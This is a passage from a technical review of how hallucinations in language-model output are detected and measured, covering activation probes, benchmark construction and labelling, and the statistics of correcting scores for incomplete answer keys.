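The choice of model made little difference. Yeh and colleagues tried 17 models, ranging from 2.7 billion to over 100 billion parameters. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for surprise and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus. Larger models were seldom much better than smaller ones from the same family.

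None of the 17 models wrote the biographies, which probably lowered all the scores. When Obeso and colleagues had two Llama models score their own long answers, a measure based on surprise reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76. But their test counted only details such as names and dates, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

HalluEntity also shows that word probabilities flag the wrong part of the sentence. In the first six words of a sentence, 9% were wrong, compared with 36% in the last six. But the models gave the opening words the lowest probabilities, because a sentence can continue in many ways at that point. Words near the end were easier to predict from the earlier ones, and checking for low probability missed more of the errors there.

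Every score did badly on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the entities were wrong, with an F1 of about 0.2. F1 tends to fall when errors are rare, but a text with one wrong name belongs to this low-error group.

### Probes

A model turns each token it reads or writes into a series of long vectors, one for each of its layers. These numbers are called activations, and they contain far more information than the probability of the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these vectors, h, and estimates the probability that the text at that point is wrong:

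p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The list w has one weight for every number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers collect many of the model's answers and label each as right or wrong. They then adjust w and b, without changing the language model, until the probe's estimates fit the labels as well as possible.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that how well a probe detects errors depends heavily on which token it reads. Earlier studies mostly used the last token of the response or of the question, but the signal is strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia responses by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the probe's AUC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer. The best method based on word probabilities reached 0.75.

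This weakens one of Farquhar and colleagues' arguments. They concluded that errors which vary by chance must be common, partly because semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on activations, even though the classifier could in principle find consistent errors too. But the classifier used the model's final activations, so it may have done badly because those came from the wrong token.

Orgad and colleagues also found that probes didn't transfer well between tasks. They trained probes on ten kinds of task, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews, and tested each probe on the other tasks. A probe rarely did better on a new task than word probabilities did, unless the two tasks called for similar skills, such as recalling facts. There doesn't seem to be a single signal for truth that a probe could learn from one task and use on all the others.

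In another experiment, the Mistral model answered each question 30 times and the probe picked the answer it scored as most likely to be right. This improved accuracy, by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions where the model did not tend to give the right answer. So a model's activations can indicate the correct answer even when the model usually writes a wrong one. The probe can't help if all 30 answers give the same wrong name.

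Consistent errors are a problem for probes in general. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned about a subject, not whether its answer is true. If a model has learned nothing about a person and makes up a birthplace, its activations look different from those behind a correct answer, but they look much the same if it gives a wrong answer that it strongly associates with the subject. For these associated errors, detectors based on internal states had an AUC of only 0.48 to 0.69 with LLaMA models. An error based on a learned link between Ammann and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge would be of this kind.

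### Flagging names as the model writes them

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token of a long answer as the model writes it. For the training data, several models wrote detailed answers about people, science, court cases and other topics. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the names, dates, places and citations and checked them on the web. Each of these details gets the highest score of any of its tokens, which suits a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

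They also built a stronger version that adds small trainable parts, called adapters, to the model's own layers. The table shows how many of the wrong details in answers by Llama 3.3 70B each method caught at a false positive rate of 10%. (The mathematics answers have no names to check, so there each method had to pick out wrong answers as a whole.)

| Answers | Surprise | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
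|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 30% | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 24% | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Trivia | 50% | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 43% | 40% | 69% | 65% |

On long factual answers, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87 and the one with adapters had 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probes did equally well on the medical answers, although the training data included neither those questions nor the mathematics problems. This transfer is much better than Orgad and colleagues found, perhaps because the training data were larger and more varied. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

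Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text by other models, with the AUC usually falling by only 0.02 to 0.04. Someone could therefore run ChatGPT's answers through an open model and check them with that model's probe. The probes did worse on text by larger models, probably because larger models know correct details that smaller ones never learned. The answers contained only errors the models had made themselves, so the results don't show how a probe would handle a name that someone had changed afterwards.

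A recall of 72% is high compared with most checkers that work without a source, but the probe also raises many false alarms. If 50 of the 1,000 details in a set of answers were wrong, the probe would catch 36 of them and flag 95 correct ones, so only about one flag in four would be right. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score got too high and having it reply "I don't know". This reduced wrong answers by a worthwhile amount only when they also lost about half of the correct ones. They don't consider the probes reliable enough for everyday use.

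The labels behind these scores contain mistakes too. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude's web check found 81% of them but also rejected 16% of the unchanged details. The check counted a detail as wrong if it couldn't find enough information about it, so the probes may have partly learned to flag obscure names.

Such probes are also better suited to detecting made-up names than real names in the wrong place. Obeso and colleagues point out that many errors connect real people and things incorrectly, so no single name is false by itself. In such cases, their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase. But the overall AUC of 0.90 includes invented names and citations, and the results don't show how much lower it would be for substitutions alone.

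## How benchmarks get their errors and their labels

Any figure for recall or precision depends on an answer key that lists which texts, or which words, are wrong. Researchers can plant the errors themselves, so they know where each one is, but planting may leave traces that a detector learns to recognise. Or they can collect texts that models wrote in ordinary use and have people look for errors, in which case the key contains only the errors those people found.

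Annotators, like other readers, can miss a wrong name that sounds plausible. If an annotator misses Othmar Ammann in the bridge paragraph, the answer key lists the paragraph as correct. The benchmark then counts a false alarm against any detector that flags the name.

### Errors written on request

Planting is cheap when a language model does the work. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, had ChatGPT write 30,000 wrong texts, divided equally between answers to questions, replies in a conversation and summaries. For the questions, the procedure had two steps:

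1. ChatGPT received a question, the right answer and a supporting passage, and wrote a wrong answer that sounded plausible. It did this twice, with the instructions presented in two different ways.
2. ChatGPT then saw both wrong answers and chose the one that seemed more likely to be right. That answer went into the benchmark.

Many of the resulting errors are substitutions. One changes U.S. Highway 60 to U.S. Highway 70, and another makes a Conservative politician a member of the Labour Party. The errors were hard for models of the time to detect. ChatGPT correctly judged 62.6% of the answers and 58.5% of the summaries, when guessing would give 50%.

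The right answers came from an existing set of questions, while ChatGPT wrote all the wrong answers and could make them about five words longer. A detector that learns to recognise ChatGPT's style or the extra length could therefore score well without comparing any answer with its passage.

Labels can also be wrong when the errors are planted. A model asked to write a false answer sometimes writes a true one, and the supposedly correct texts may contain errors that nobody planted.

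A smaller part of HaluEval has natural errors. Three people checked each of its 5,000 ChatGPT replies and found errors in 977 of them (19.5%). Li and colleagues chose requests for which three ChatGPT replies differed most from each other, so 19.5% isn't ChatGPT's usual error rate.

### Errors that people have to find

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected natural errors on a larger scale in *RAGTruth*. Six language models wrote 17,790 texts based on sources included in the requests. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, described restaurants and bars from business data, and summarised news articles. Two paid annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each text, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The annotators found at least one error in 43% of the texts.

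RAGTruth sorts errors into "evident" and "subtle", and it counts wrong names and numbers as evident. In one example, the source recommends 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy for the best ultrasound pictures, but the model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks. Anyone who compares the two passages can confirm the error, but many readers would never think to compare them, so an error labeled evident can still go unnoticed.

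Niu and colleagues report that detectors found evident errors more often than subtle ones. That result covers only the evident errors that annotators noticed, so it may overstate how well detectors find wrong names and numbers in general. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole texts and 78.8% of marked passages, but two people who overlook the same wrong name also agree, so agreement doesn't show that they found every error.

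*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports more about how reliable its annotators were. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about a source text. The sources average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000, several times the length of those in similar benchmarks.

Eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark that makes no claim about the question). An answer counted as unfaithful if even one sentence was labelled contradicted or not mentioned. For example, one answer about the Battle of Gettysburg mentions over 50,000 casualties. The figure is roughly correct, but the source gives no number, so the answer counts as unfaithful.

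After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have been right at least 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92% of the time when they agreed, so they probably tended to get the same sentences wrong. The long sources may explain why the task was so hard.

For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues assigned two annotators to each answer and brought in up to four more if those two disagreed. They then dropped several weak annotators and used three people for each remaining answer. Where three people voted independently, their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

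Checking answers is expensive, so Chen and colleagues looked for questions likely to produce errors. They gave the questions to a large commercial model and kept those where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer, meaning the two answers shared almost no words. The other two models then answered the same questions. Overall, 35% of the answers were unfaithful.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this filter may under-represent subtle errors. An answer that matches a long reference answer except for one name would score far above 0.1, so the filter would leave out its question. They found that detectors did about equally well on answers that scored below 0.01 and those that scored between 0.01 and 0.1, but that comparison doesn't cover the closer matches that the filter removed.

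### The same detectors on planted and natural errors

Chen and colleagues ran several detectors on the questions from HaluEval and RAGTruth, and on TRIVIA+. One was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they trained further, or fine-tuned, on examples from the benchmark it would be tested on. Another was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge with written instructions and no special training. The false positive rates below are calculated from precision, recall and accuracy.

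| Detector and benchmark | F1 | Errors caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral, HaluEval (planted) | 0.996 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, RAGTruth (natural) | 0.671 | 70% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, TRIVIA+ (natural) | 0.663 | 77% | 30% |
| Claude as judge, HaluEval (planted) | 0.825 | 87% | 24% |
| Claude as judge, RAGTruth (natural) | 0.617 | 86% | 21% |
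| Claude as judge, TRIVIA+ (natural) | 0.694 | 82% | 29% |

The fine-tuned detector was almost perfect on planted errors and much worse on natural ones. Chen and colleagues also plotted a language model's representations of the texts. HaluEval's planted wrong answers were separate from its correct ones, while the natural errors in the other two benchmarks were mixed in with correct answers. The detector had probably learned to recognise the planted answers by how they were written.

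They conclude that planted errors are easier to detect, but Claude's results support this less clearly. Claude's F1 was much lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but on RAGTruth it caught about the same share of errors and raised slightly fewer false alarms. F1 was lower mainly because only about 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test are wrong, compared with half of the HaluEval answers. Claude hadn't trained on either benchmark, so it had less opportunity to learn what planted answers look like.

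SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with repeated answers to the same question, did perform worse on natural errors. With Claude writing the repeated answers, its AUC was 0.91 on HaluEval, 0.80 on TRIVIA+ and 0.59 on RAGTruth. So traces of planting may not be the only difference between planted and natural errors. Most planted errors are mistakes that Claude wouldn't make, so its repeated answers contradict them.

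Every detector had a lower F1 on the longest sources in TRIVIA+. Between sources under 1,000 characters and those over 5,000, F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504 for the fine-tuned detector and from 0.712 to 0.621 for Claude. Errors were also rarer in answers about long sources, at 28% compared with 40% for short ones. If Claude's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, the rarer errors alone would have lowered its F1 by about 0.09, the full amount of its drop. They would explain less than half of the fine-tuned detector's drop, so that detector was probably worse at detecting errors when sources were long.

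A trained detector's large advantage is therefore hard to interpret when the errors are planted. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács (2026) trained a small model to mark the exact characters of errors in documents and in the work of coding programs. On the coding part, it reached an F1 of 0.60, while no untrained LLM judge scored above 0.22. This gap may reflect both real skill and familiarity with the planted errors. The detector also did well on RAGTruth, with an F1 of 0.818 for whole texts, so it can't have relied only on traces of planting.

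Even without such traces, planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. GPT-5.4 had no special training, yet it did much worse on errors that Nikkei's editors had missed than on planted ones.

### Texts on which detectors disagree

Benchmark designers also affect scores by choosing which texts to include. To focus annotation on hard cases, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five detectors on summaries by ten language models and looked for passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Their benchmark, *FaithBench*, has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

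No detector had a balanced accuracy above 62.3%, and GPT-4o reached only 56% with simple instructions. These scores are low partly because the benchmark selected texts on which detectors disagreed. If two detectors disagree on every text, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies average 50%, however good they are on ordinary texts. FaithBench used five detectors and included some summaries on which they agreed, so the average isn't fixed at 50%, but the selection still pulls scores toward it.

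The best score came from RAGAS, a program that splits a summary into claims. It wasn't one of the five detectors used for the selection. Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply only to these hard cases. The share of summaries with errors, which was 53% for GPT-4o if doubtful cases count, also applies only to them.

FaithBench was also hard for people to label. Half of its 11 annotators had published research on hallucinations, yet their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly fine or clearly wrong. Bao and colleagues added two labels for borderline cases: "benign" for unsupported statements that are true or reasonable, and "questionable" for those people may disagree about.

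In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest to find errors in text in several languages, detectors have to mark the exact words that are wrong. People often mark different amounts of text for the same error. One annotator might mark only "Ammann", another "Othmar Ammann" and a third the whole statement that Ammann designed the bridge. Mu-SHROOM publishes each annotator's marks as well as the combined result, which preserves differences that a single agreed label would hide.

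Suppose only one of five annotators marks Ammann's name as an error. That annotator may be the only one who knows who designed the bridge, or may be wrong about a correct name. It's impossible to tell from the marks alone which is true, and a majority vote would discard the objection either way.

### Re-checking the answer keys

Several groups have re-checked benchmarks and found many unlabeled errors. The largest increase in marked errors was in part of RAGTruth. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 of its texts for a version called RAGTruth++, and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

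In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then re-checked RAGTruth's whole test set. A language model's verdict differed from the original labels on 1,546 of the 2,675 texts, and two of the researchers reviewed each of these. Under the new labels, 1.68 times as many texts contain errors, and 3.1 times as many passages are marked. Of the texts that now contain errors, 676 had nothing marked by the original annotators.

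Some of the missed errors are clear single-fact errors. One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source called the plaintiff in a court case "Joe Doe", which the model changed to the more familiar "John Doe".

About a quarter of the newly marked passages involve inconsistent numbers or logic. More than half are generalisations that go beyond the source or inferences stated as fact. Annotators can reasonably disagree about these, so the new labels may be stricter as well as more complete. Yu and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because they used the new labels to test their own detector.

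Other audits found smaller but substantial problems. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-checked DeFacto, a collection of summaries with written explanations of their errors. A language model suggested further errors and people reviewed them, which raised the total from 1,627 errors to 2,131. The researchers removed 181 examples because the annotators couldn't decide whether the suggestions were right.

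*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to look for wrong labels among 1,749 examples from fact-checking benchmarks. The researchers inspected 344 examples by hand and found that the original label was wrong in 117, the models were wrong in 68, and most of the rest were ambiguous. At least 117 of the 1,749 labels (about 7%) were therefore wrong, and the uninspected examples may include more.

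In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) show how incomplete a first round of labels can be. They collected chatbot answers to medical questions and split them into sections at each line break. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers then looked for errors. For 1,339 sections, everyone who read the section agreed on whether it contained an error, and only six of those sections were judged to contain one.

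GPT-5 reviewed the same answers and flagged far more. Cecil and Freedman asked medical experts and professional fact-checkers to rule on 834 sections, mostly ones on which the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. The table shows how GPT-5's original flags and those of a single first-round annotator scored against different answer keys.

| Answer key | Checker | Precision | Recall |
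|---|---|---|---|
| First-round labels, where all agreed | GPT-5 | 2% | 83% |
| With medical experts' decisions | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| With medical experts' decisions | One annotator | 87% | 21% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | GPT-5 | 90% | 80% |
| With fact-checkers' decisions | One annotator | 75% | 20% |

Under the first-round labels, 98% of GPT-5's flags counted as false alarms. After the experts' decisions changed the labels, nine out of ten of the same model's flags were right.

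The second set of figures probably overstates GPT-5's performance. GPT-5's own flags partly determined which sections the experts reviewed, so the experts never saw most of the errors that both GPT-5 and the annotators missed. The experts also read GPT-5's comments, which may have swayed them. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again without sending the new flags for review, its scores were lower, but its recall was still far higher than a single annotator's.

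The experts' decisions aren't perfectly reliable either. Two medical experts who reviewed the same sections agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Some of the errors the experts accepted were missing information or bad citations, which the first annotators hadn't been told to look for.

Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, another benchmark of medical answers. They sent medical experts a sample in which GPT-5 and the original labels disagreed. The experts judged that 78% of the sections flagged only by GPT-5 contained an error. A few of these errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, but one concerned how much bleeding is normal after that procedure.

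### Labels from a language model

Having a language model write the whole answer key is much cheaper than using people, who miss many errors themselves. Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+ and found that a model's labels matched the human ones for only 74.9% of the answers.

These labels also greatly inflated some detectors' scores. An LLM judge with three worked examples in its instructions had an F1 of 0.692 on the human labels and 0.929 on the model's labels. The same model appears to have written the labels and acted as the judge, with almost the same instructions, so the higher score mostly measured how consistently it labeled the same text. The fine-tuned Mistral detector's scores differed much less, at 0.663 on the human labels and 0.708 on the model's.

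Automatic labels can also overcount errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a checker that rejected 606 claims in AI-written answers about heart disease. An audit found that 284 of these claims contradicted the guidelines, 235 were consistent with them, and another 50 were correct according to other sources.

Many of these rejections were duplicates, because the same claim appeared in repeated answers. Counting each claim once leaves 160 rejected claims, of which 59 were real errors. A benchmark that used this checker's verdicts as its answer key would have more false errors than real ones.

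### What only planted errors can reveal

All these audits mostly re-check texts that a person or a model has already objected to, so they tend to miss errors that nobody noticed the first time. If every annotator and every model accepts Ammann as the designer of the bridge, nobody has a reason to check that paragraph again.

Planting errors avoids this problem because the researchers know about each error before anyone checks the text. For some of their medical answers, Cecil and Freedman used questions designed to make the chatbot include a factual error. They could therefore pick out for review 35 sections that should have contained an error but that neither the annotators nor GPT-5 had flagged.

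Planted errors can also test the people or programs that write an answer key. Suppose researchers add 100 wrong details to a set of texts, and annotators who don't know which details were planted find 60 of them. The annotators seem to catch 60% of errors, so if they also find 30 natural errors, the texts probably contain about 50 natural errors in all. Obeso and colleagues tested Claude's web check with planted errors in much the same way.

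This estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble natural ones. If the planted errors are easier to spot, annotators will miss more natural errors than the test suggests. Researchers can make planted errors harder to spot by having people select the most plausible ones, as in *ReFACT*, or write the errors themselves, as in *BUMP*.

Researchers can also estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by comparing what two readers find. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 40, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 20 = 60, ten more than the 50 they found between them. But this assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Some, such as a plausible wrong name, get past nearly everyone, so the estimate will usually be too low.

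### Short answers with a fixed key

Some tests avoid the search for errors by asking questions with one short, known answer. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 such questions. Google researchers selected them from an earlier OpenAI test after removing duplicates and questions with unreliable answers.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also measures whether a model declines to answer instead of guessing. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In late October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, so a low rate doesn't mean that it answers more questions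 correctly.

Even with a fixed answer key, someone has to decide whether each answer matches it. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic ways of making that decision on 900 answers from three small models. One person labelled every answer, looking up details where the key wasn't enough, and a second person labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

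LLM judges received one of two main sets of instructions. Under the strict rule, an answer was wrong if it contained anything the key didn't support. Under the factual rule, it was wrong only if it contradicted the key or included a false detail. The rates below combine results for all three models.

| Method | Correct answers wrongly flagged | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, with the best pass mark | 10% | 49% |
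| Entailment model | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, strict rule | 76% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4, factual rule | 15% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict rule | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual rule | 11% | 14% |

The strict rule penalises true additions. If the key has only "Leon Moisseiff" and a model answers "Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer", the extra detail is true but the key doesn't support it. GPT-5.4 followed this rule closely and rejected most of the correct answers, while Claude seems to have interpreted it more loosely. With the factual rule, the two models performed much more alike.

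This affects some tests of hallucination detectors too. Many of these tests use short questions and count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE score against the key is below 0.3 or 0.5. In their main tests of semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues instead had GPT-4 decide whether an answer meant the same as the expected one. A detector's reported AUC therefore depends partly on how the researchers matched answers to the key.

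Questions whose answer is just a name, a date or a number leave less room for such disputes, but they also single out the detail that matters. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience use questions of this kind, so they don't test whether a model would get the same detail wrong in a long text or overlook the error in someone else's writing.

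## What missed errors do to a reported score

An incomplete answer key distorts scores for how often a model makes mistakes and how well a detector finds them. Simple arithmetic gives the size and direction of the distortion.

### The reported error rate

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 claims, 100 are wrong, so the true error rate is 10%. The annotators catch 60% of the wrong claims and mistakenly flag 2% of the 900 correct ones. They flag 60 + 18 = 78 claims, so the reported error rate is 7.8%.

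The general formula is

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

where π is the true error rate, r is the annotators' recall, f is their false positive rate and p is the rate they report.

In this example, the 18 false alarms offset some of the 40 missed errors. With the same annotators, the two would cancel out at a true error rate of f / (1 − r + f) = 4.8%. Below that, the reported rate is too high. A model with a true error rate of 1% would get a reported rate of 2.6%.

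Reported differences between models also shrink to r − f = 58% of their real size. Models with true error rates of 5% and 10% would have reported rates of 4.9% and 7.8%.

LLM judges have the same effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of any model that is right more often than that.

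Anyone who knows r and f can undo the distortion by solving the formula for π:

π = (p − f) / (r − f) = (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.10

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

### How far to trust the correction

In practice r and f are estimates too, and the corrected rate can be very uncertain. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. An earlier study had compared the rapid test with a laboratory test. The rapid test caught 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected women. (The article prints 208 + 31 where its own table gives 208 + 13, a single-fact error that doesn't affect the result.)

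The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the earlier study. When most people are healthy, or most claims are correct, a small error in the estimated false positive rate has a large effect on the corrected rate.

The same is true of the invented benchmark. If its recall and false positive rate came from 100 wrong and 100 correct control claims, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 10% would run from about 5% to 15%. Increasing the correct claims to 500 would narrow it to between 6% and 14%, while increasing the wrong ones to 500 instead would hardly narrow it. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten control items of each kind, then choosing the rest in the proportions that give the narrowest interval.

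The formula can give impossible results when there are too few control items. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examines whether the items that language models recommend exist in a given catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity (1 minus the false positive rate) was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces such negative values with zero, which is a possible rate but doesn't improve the underlying estimate.

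No correction is possible if the checker flags wrong and correct items equally often, because r − f is then zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an extreme case involving a program that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in a batch in which people found 23 defects. An LLM judge had often described such problems in its notes, but nobody had connected those notes to the pass/fail check.

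Comparing two models adds another risk, because one model's errors may be harder to find than the other's. Suppose annotators have a false positive rate of 2% for both models, but catch 60% of model A's errors and only 40% of model B's, which are subtler.

| | True error rate | Reported | Corrected with A's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 7.8% | 10% |
| Model B | 12% | 6.6% | 7.9% |

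B looks better than A although it is worse, and using A's recall to correct both rates widens the false lead.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case of this kind. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had an r − f of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. A comparison that used one model's correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Dividing by 0.09 also multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11.

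### When detector and annotators miss the same errors

Suppose a benchmark contains 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. The annotators and a detector each catch all the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch the subtle ones independently, so the detector is no more likely to catch a subtle error if the annotators caught it.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
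| In the answer key | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found by the detector | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found by both | 50 | 2 | 52 |

The detector's true recall is 60%. Its measured recall is 52/60, or about 87%, because the key leaves out most of the errors that the detector also misses. This overlap occurs because the same kind of error is hard to catch in both cases, even though neither set of results was copied from the other.

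If all errors are equally hard to catch, the ones annotators miss lower a detector's measured precision but not its measured recall. Suppose annotators catch 60 of 100 errors, which become the answer key, and a very good detector independently catches 90, with no false alarms. It finds 54 of the 60 errors in the key, so its measured recall is 90%, which is correct. But the other 36 errors it finds are counted as false alarms because they aren't in the key, so its measured precision is 54/90 = 60% when it should be 100%.

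A detector that flagged exactly the 60 claims the annotators had marked would get perfect recall and precision. The benchmark would rank it above the very good detector, even though it misses 40 errors and the very good detector misses 10.

Medical researchers face the same problem with imperfect tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test with a true recall of 80% is compared with a reference test that finds only half of the cases but never gives a false positive. The new test's measured recall is also 80% if its misses are independent of the reference test's, but rises to 96% if the two tests tend to miss the same patients.

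Answer keys usually also mark some correct text as wrong. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, calculated what happens when a key mislabels 10% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones. In the paper's example, 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

| | True value | Measured, independent mistakes | Measured, shared mistakes |
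|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive cases | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |

If the detector's mistakes are independent of those in the key, its measured recall is much too low, because the key wrongly marks half of its 180 positive cases and the detector correctly leaves most of those unflagged. If the detector shares the key's mistakes, it repeats all of them, and each one counts as a success.

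Real overlap probably lies between these extremes, so the bias can go either way. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, considered a test and a reference that each had 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, and whose mistakes were moderately similar. The test's measured recall was too low when cases were rare and too high when they were common.

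On TRIVIA+, labels written by a language model inflated the scores of similar LLM judges. But when Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, Claude's F1 as a judge fell from 0.694 to 0.609.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes two tests of one family of commercial AI software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth. The software's recall was 92.3% when the answer key came from people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when it came from three-dimensional scans. The tests also differed in size and patients, so the change of answer key may explain only part of the gap.

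Hiding the software's verdicts from the human readers doesn't solve this, because both rely on the X-ray and will miss whatever it doesn't show. Similarly, annotators who judge a name by whether it sounds right may miss the same errors as a detector, even if they never see its output. Looking up every name in a reliable record would give them information the detector didn't have.

### Majority votes and single objections

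Many benchmarks use several annotators and keep only the errors that a majority marks. Suppose three annotators each independently catch 40% of subtle errors. The chance that at least two of them catch a given error is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

which is lower than for one annotator alone. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. More voters make the majority rule worse here: with five annotators, the majority catches only 32%. A majority vote helps with obvious errors, because most annotators find them. If each catches 95%, the majority catches over 99%.

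Marking a claim as wrong whenever at least one annotator objects catches far more subtle errors but adds false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims contain subtle errors, and each annotator independently flags 2% of the 950 correct claims.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct claims flagged | Reported error rate (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 20 | 19 | 3.9% |
| Majority of three | 18 | 1 | 1.9% |
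| Any one of three | 39 | 56 | 9.5% |

The majority rule leaves out more than half of the errors, while the "any one" rule nearly doubles the reported rate. If annotators tend to miss the same errors, the "any one" rule catches fewer than the table shows.

Some medical studies count a patient as ill if at least one of several tests is positive. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues derive the recall and specificity of this rule in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2015).

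The "any one" rule is more useful for choosing what to check than for deciding what is wrong. In the example, someone could look up the 95 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 and remove most of the 56 false alarms. The 11 unflagged errors would still be missed.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) treats a panel of language models in this way. The panel caught 97.4% of the errors the study's author had marked in translations from Pali, but it also marked minor errors in many valid translations. The paper therefore warns against treating the panel's error rate as the rate an expert would find.

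### When errors are rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are wrong, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 80 of the 100 errors and flags 495 of the 9,900 correct claims, so only 80 of its 575 flags, or about 14%, are right. In general:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Even perfect recall would raise this detector's precision only to 17%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

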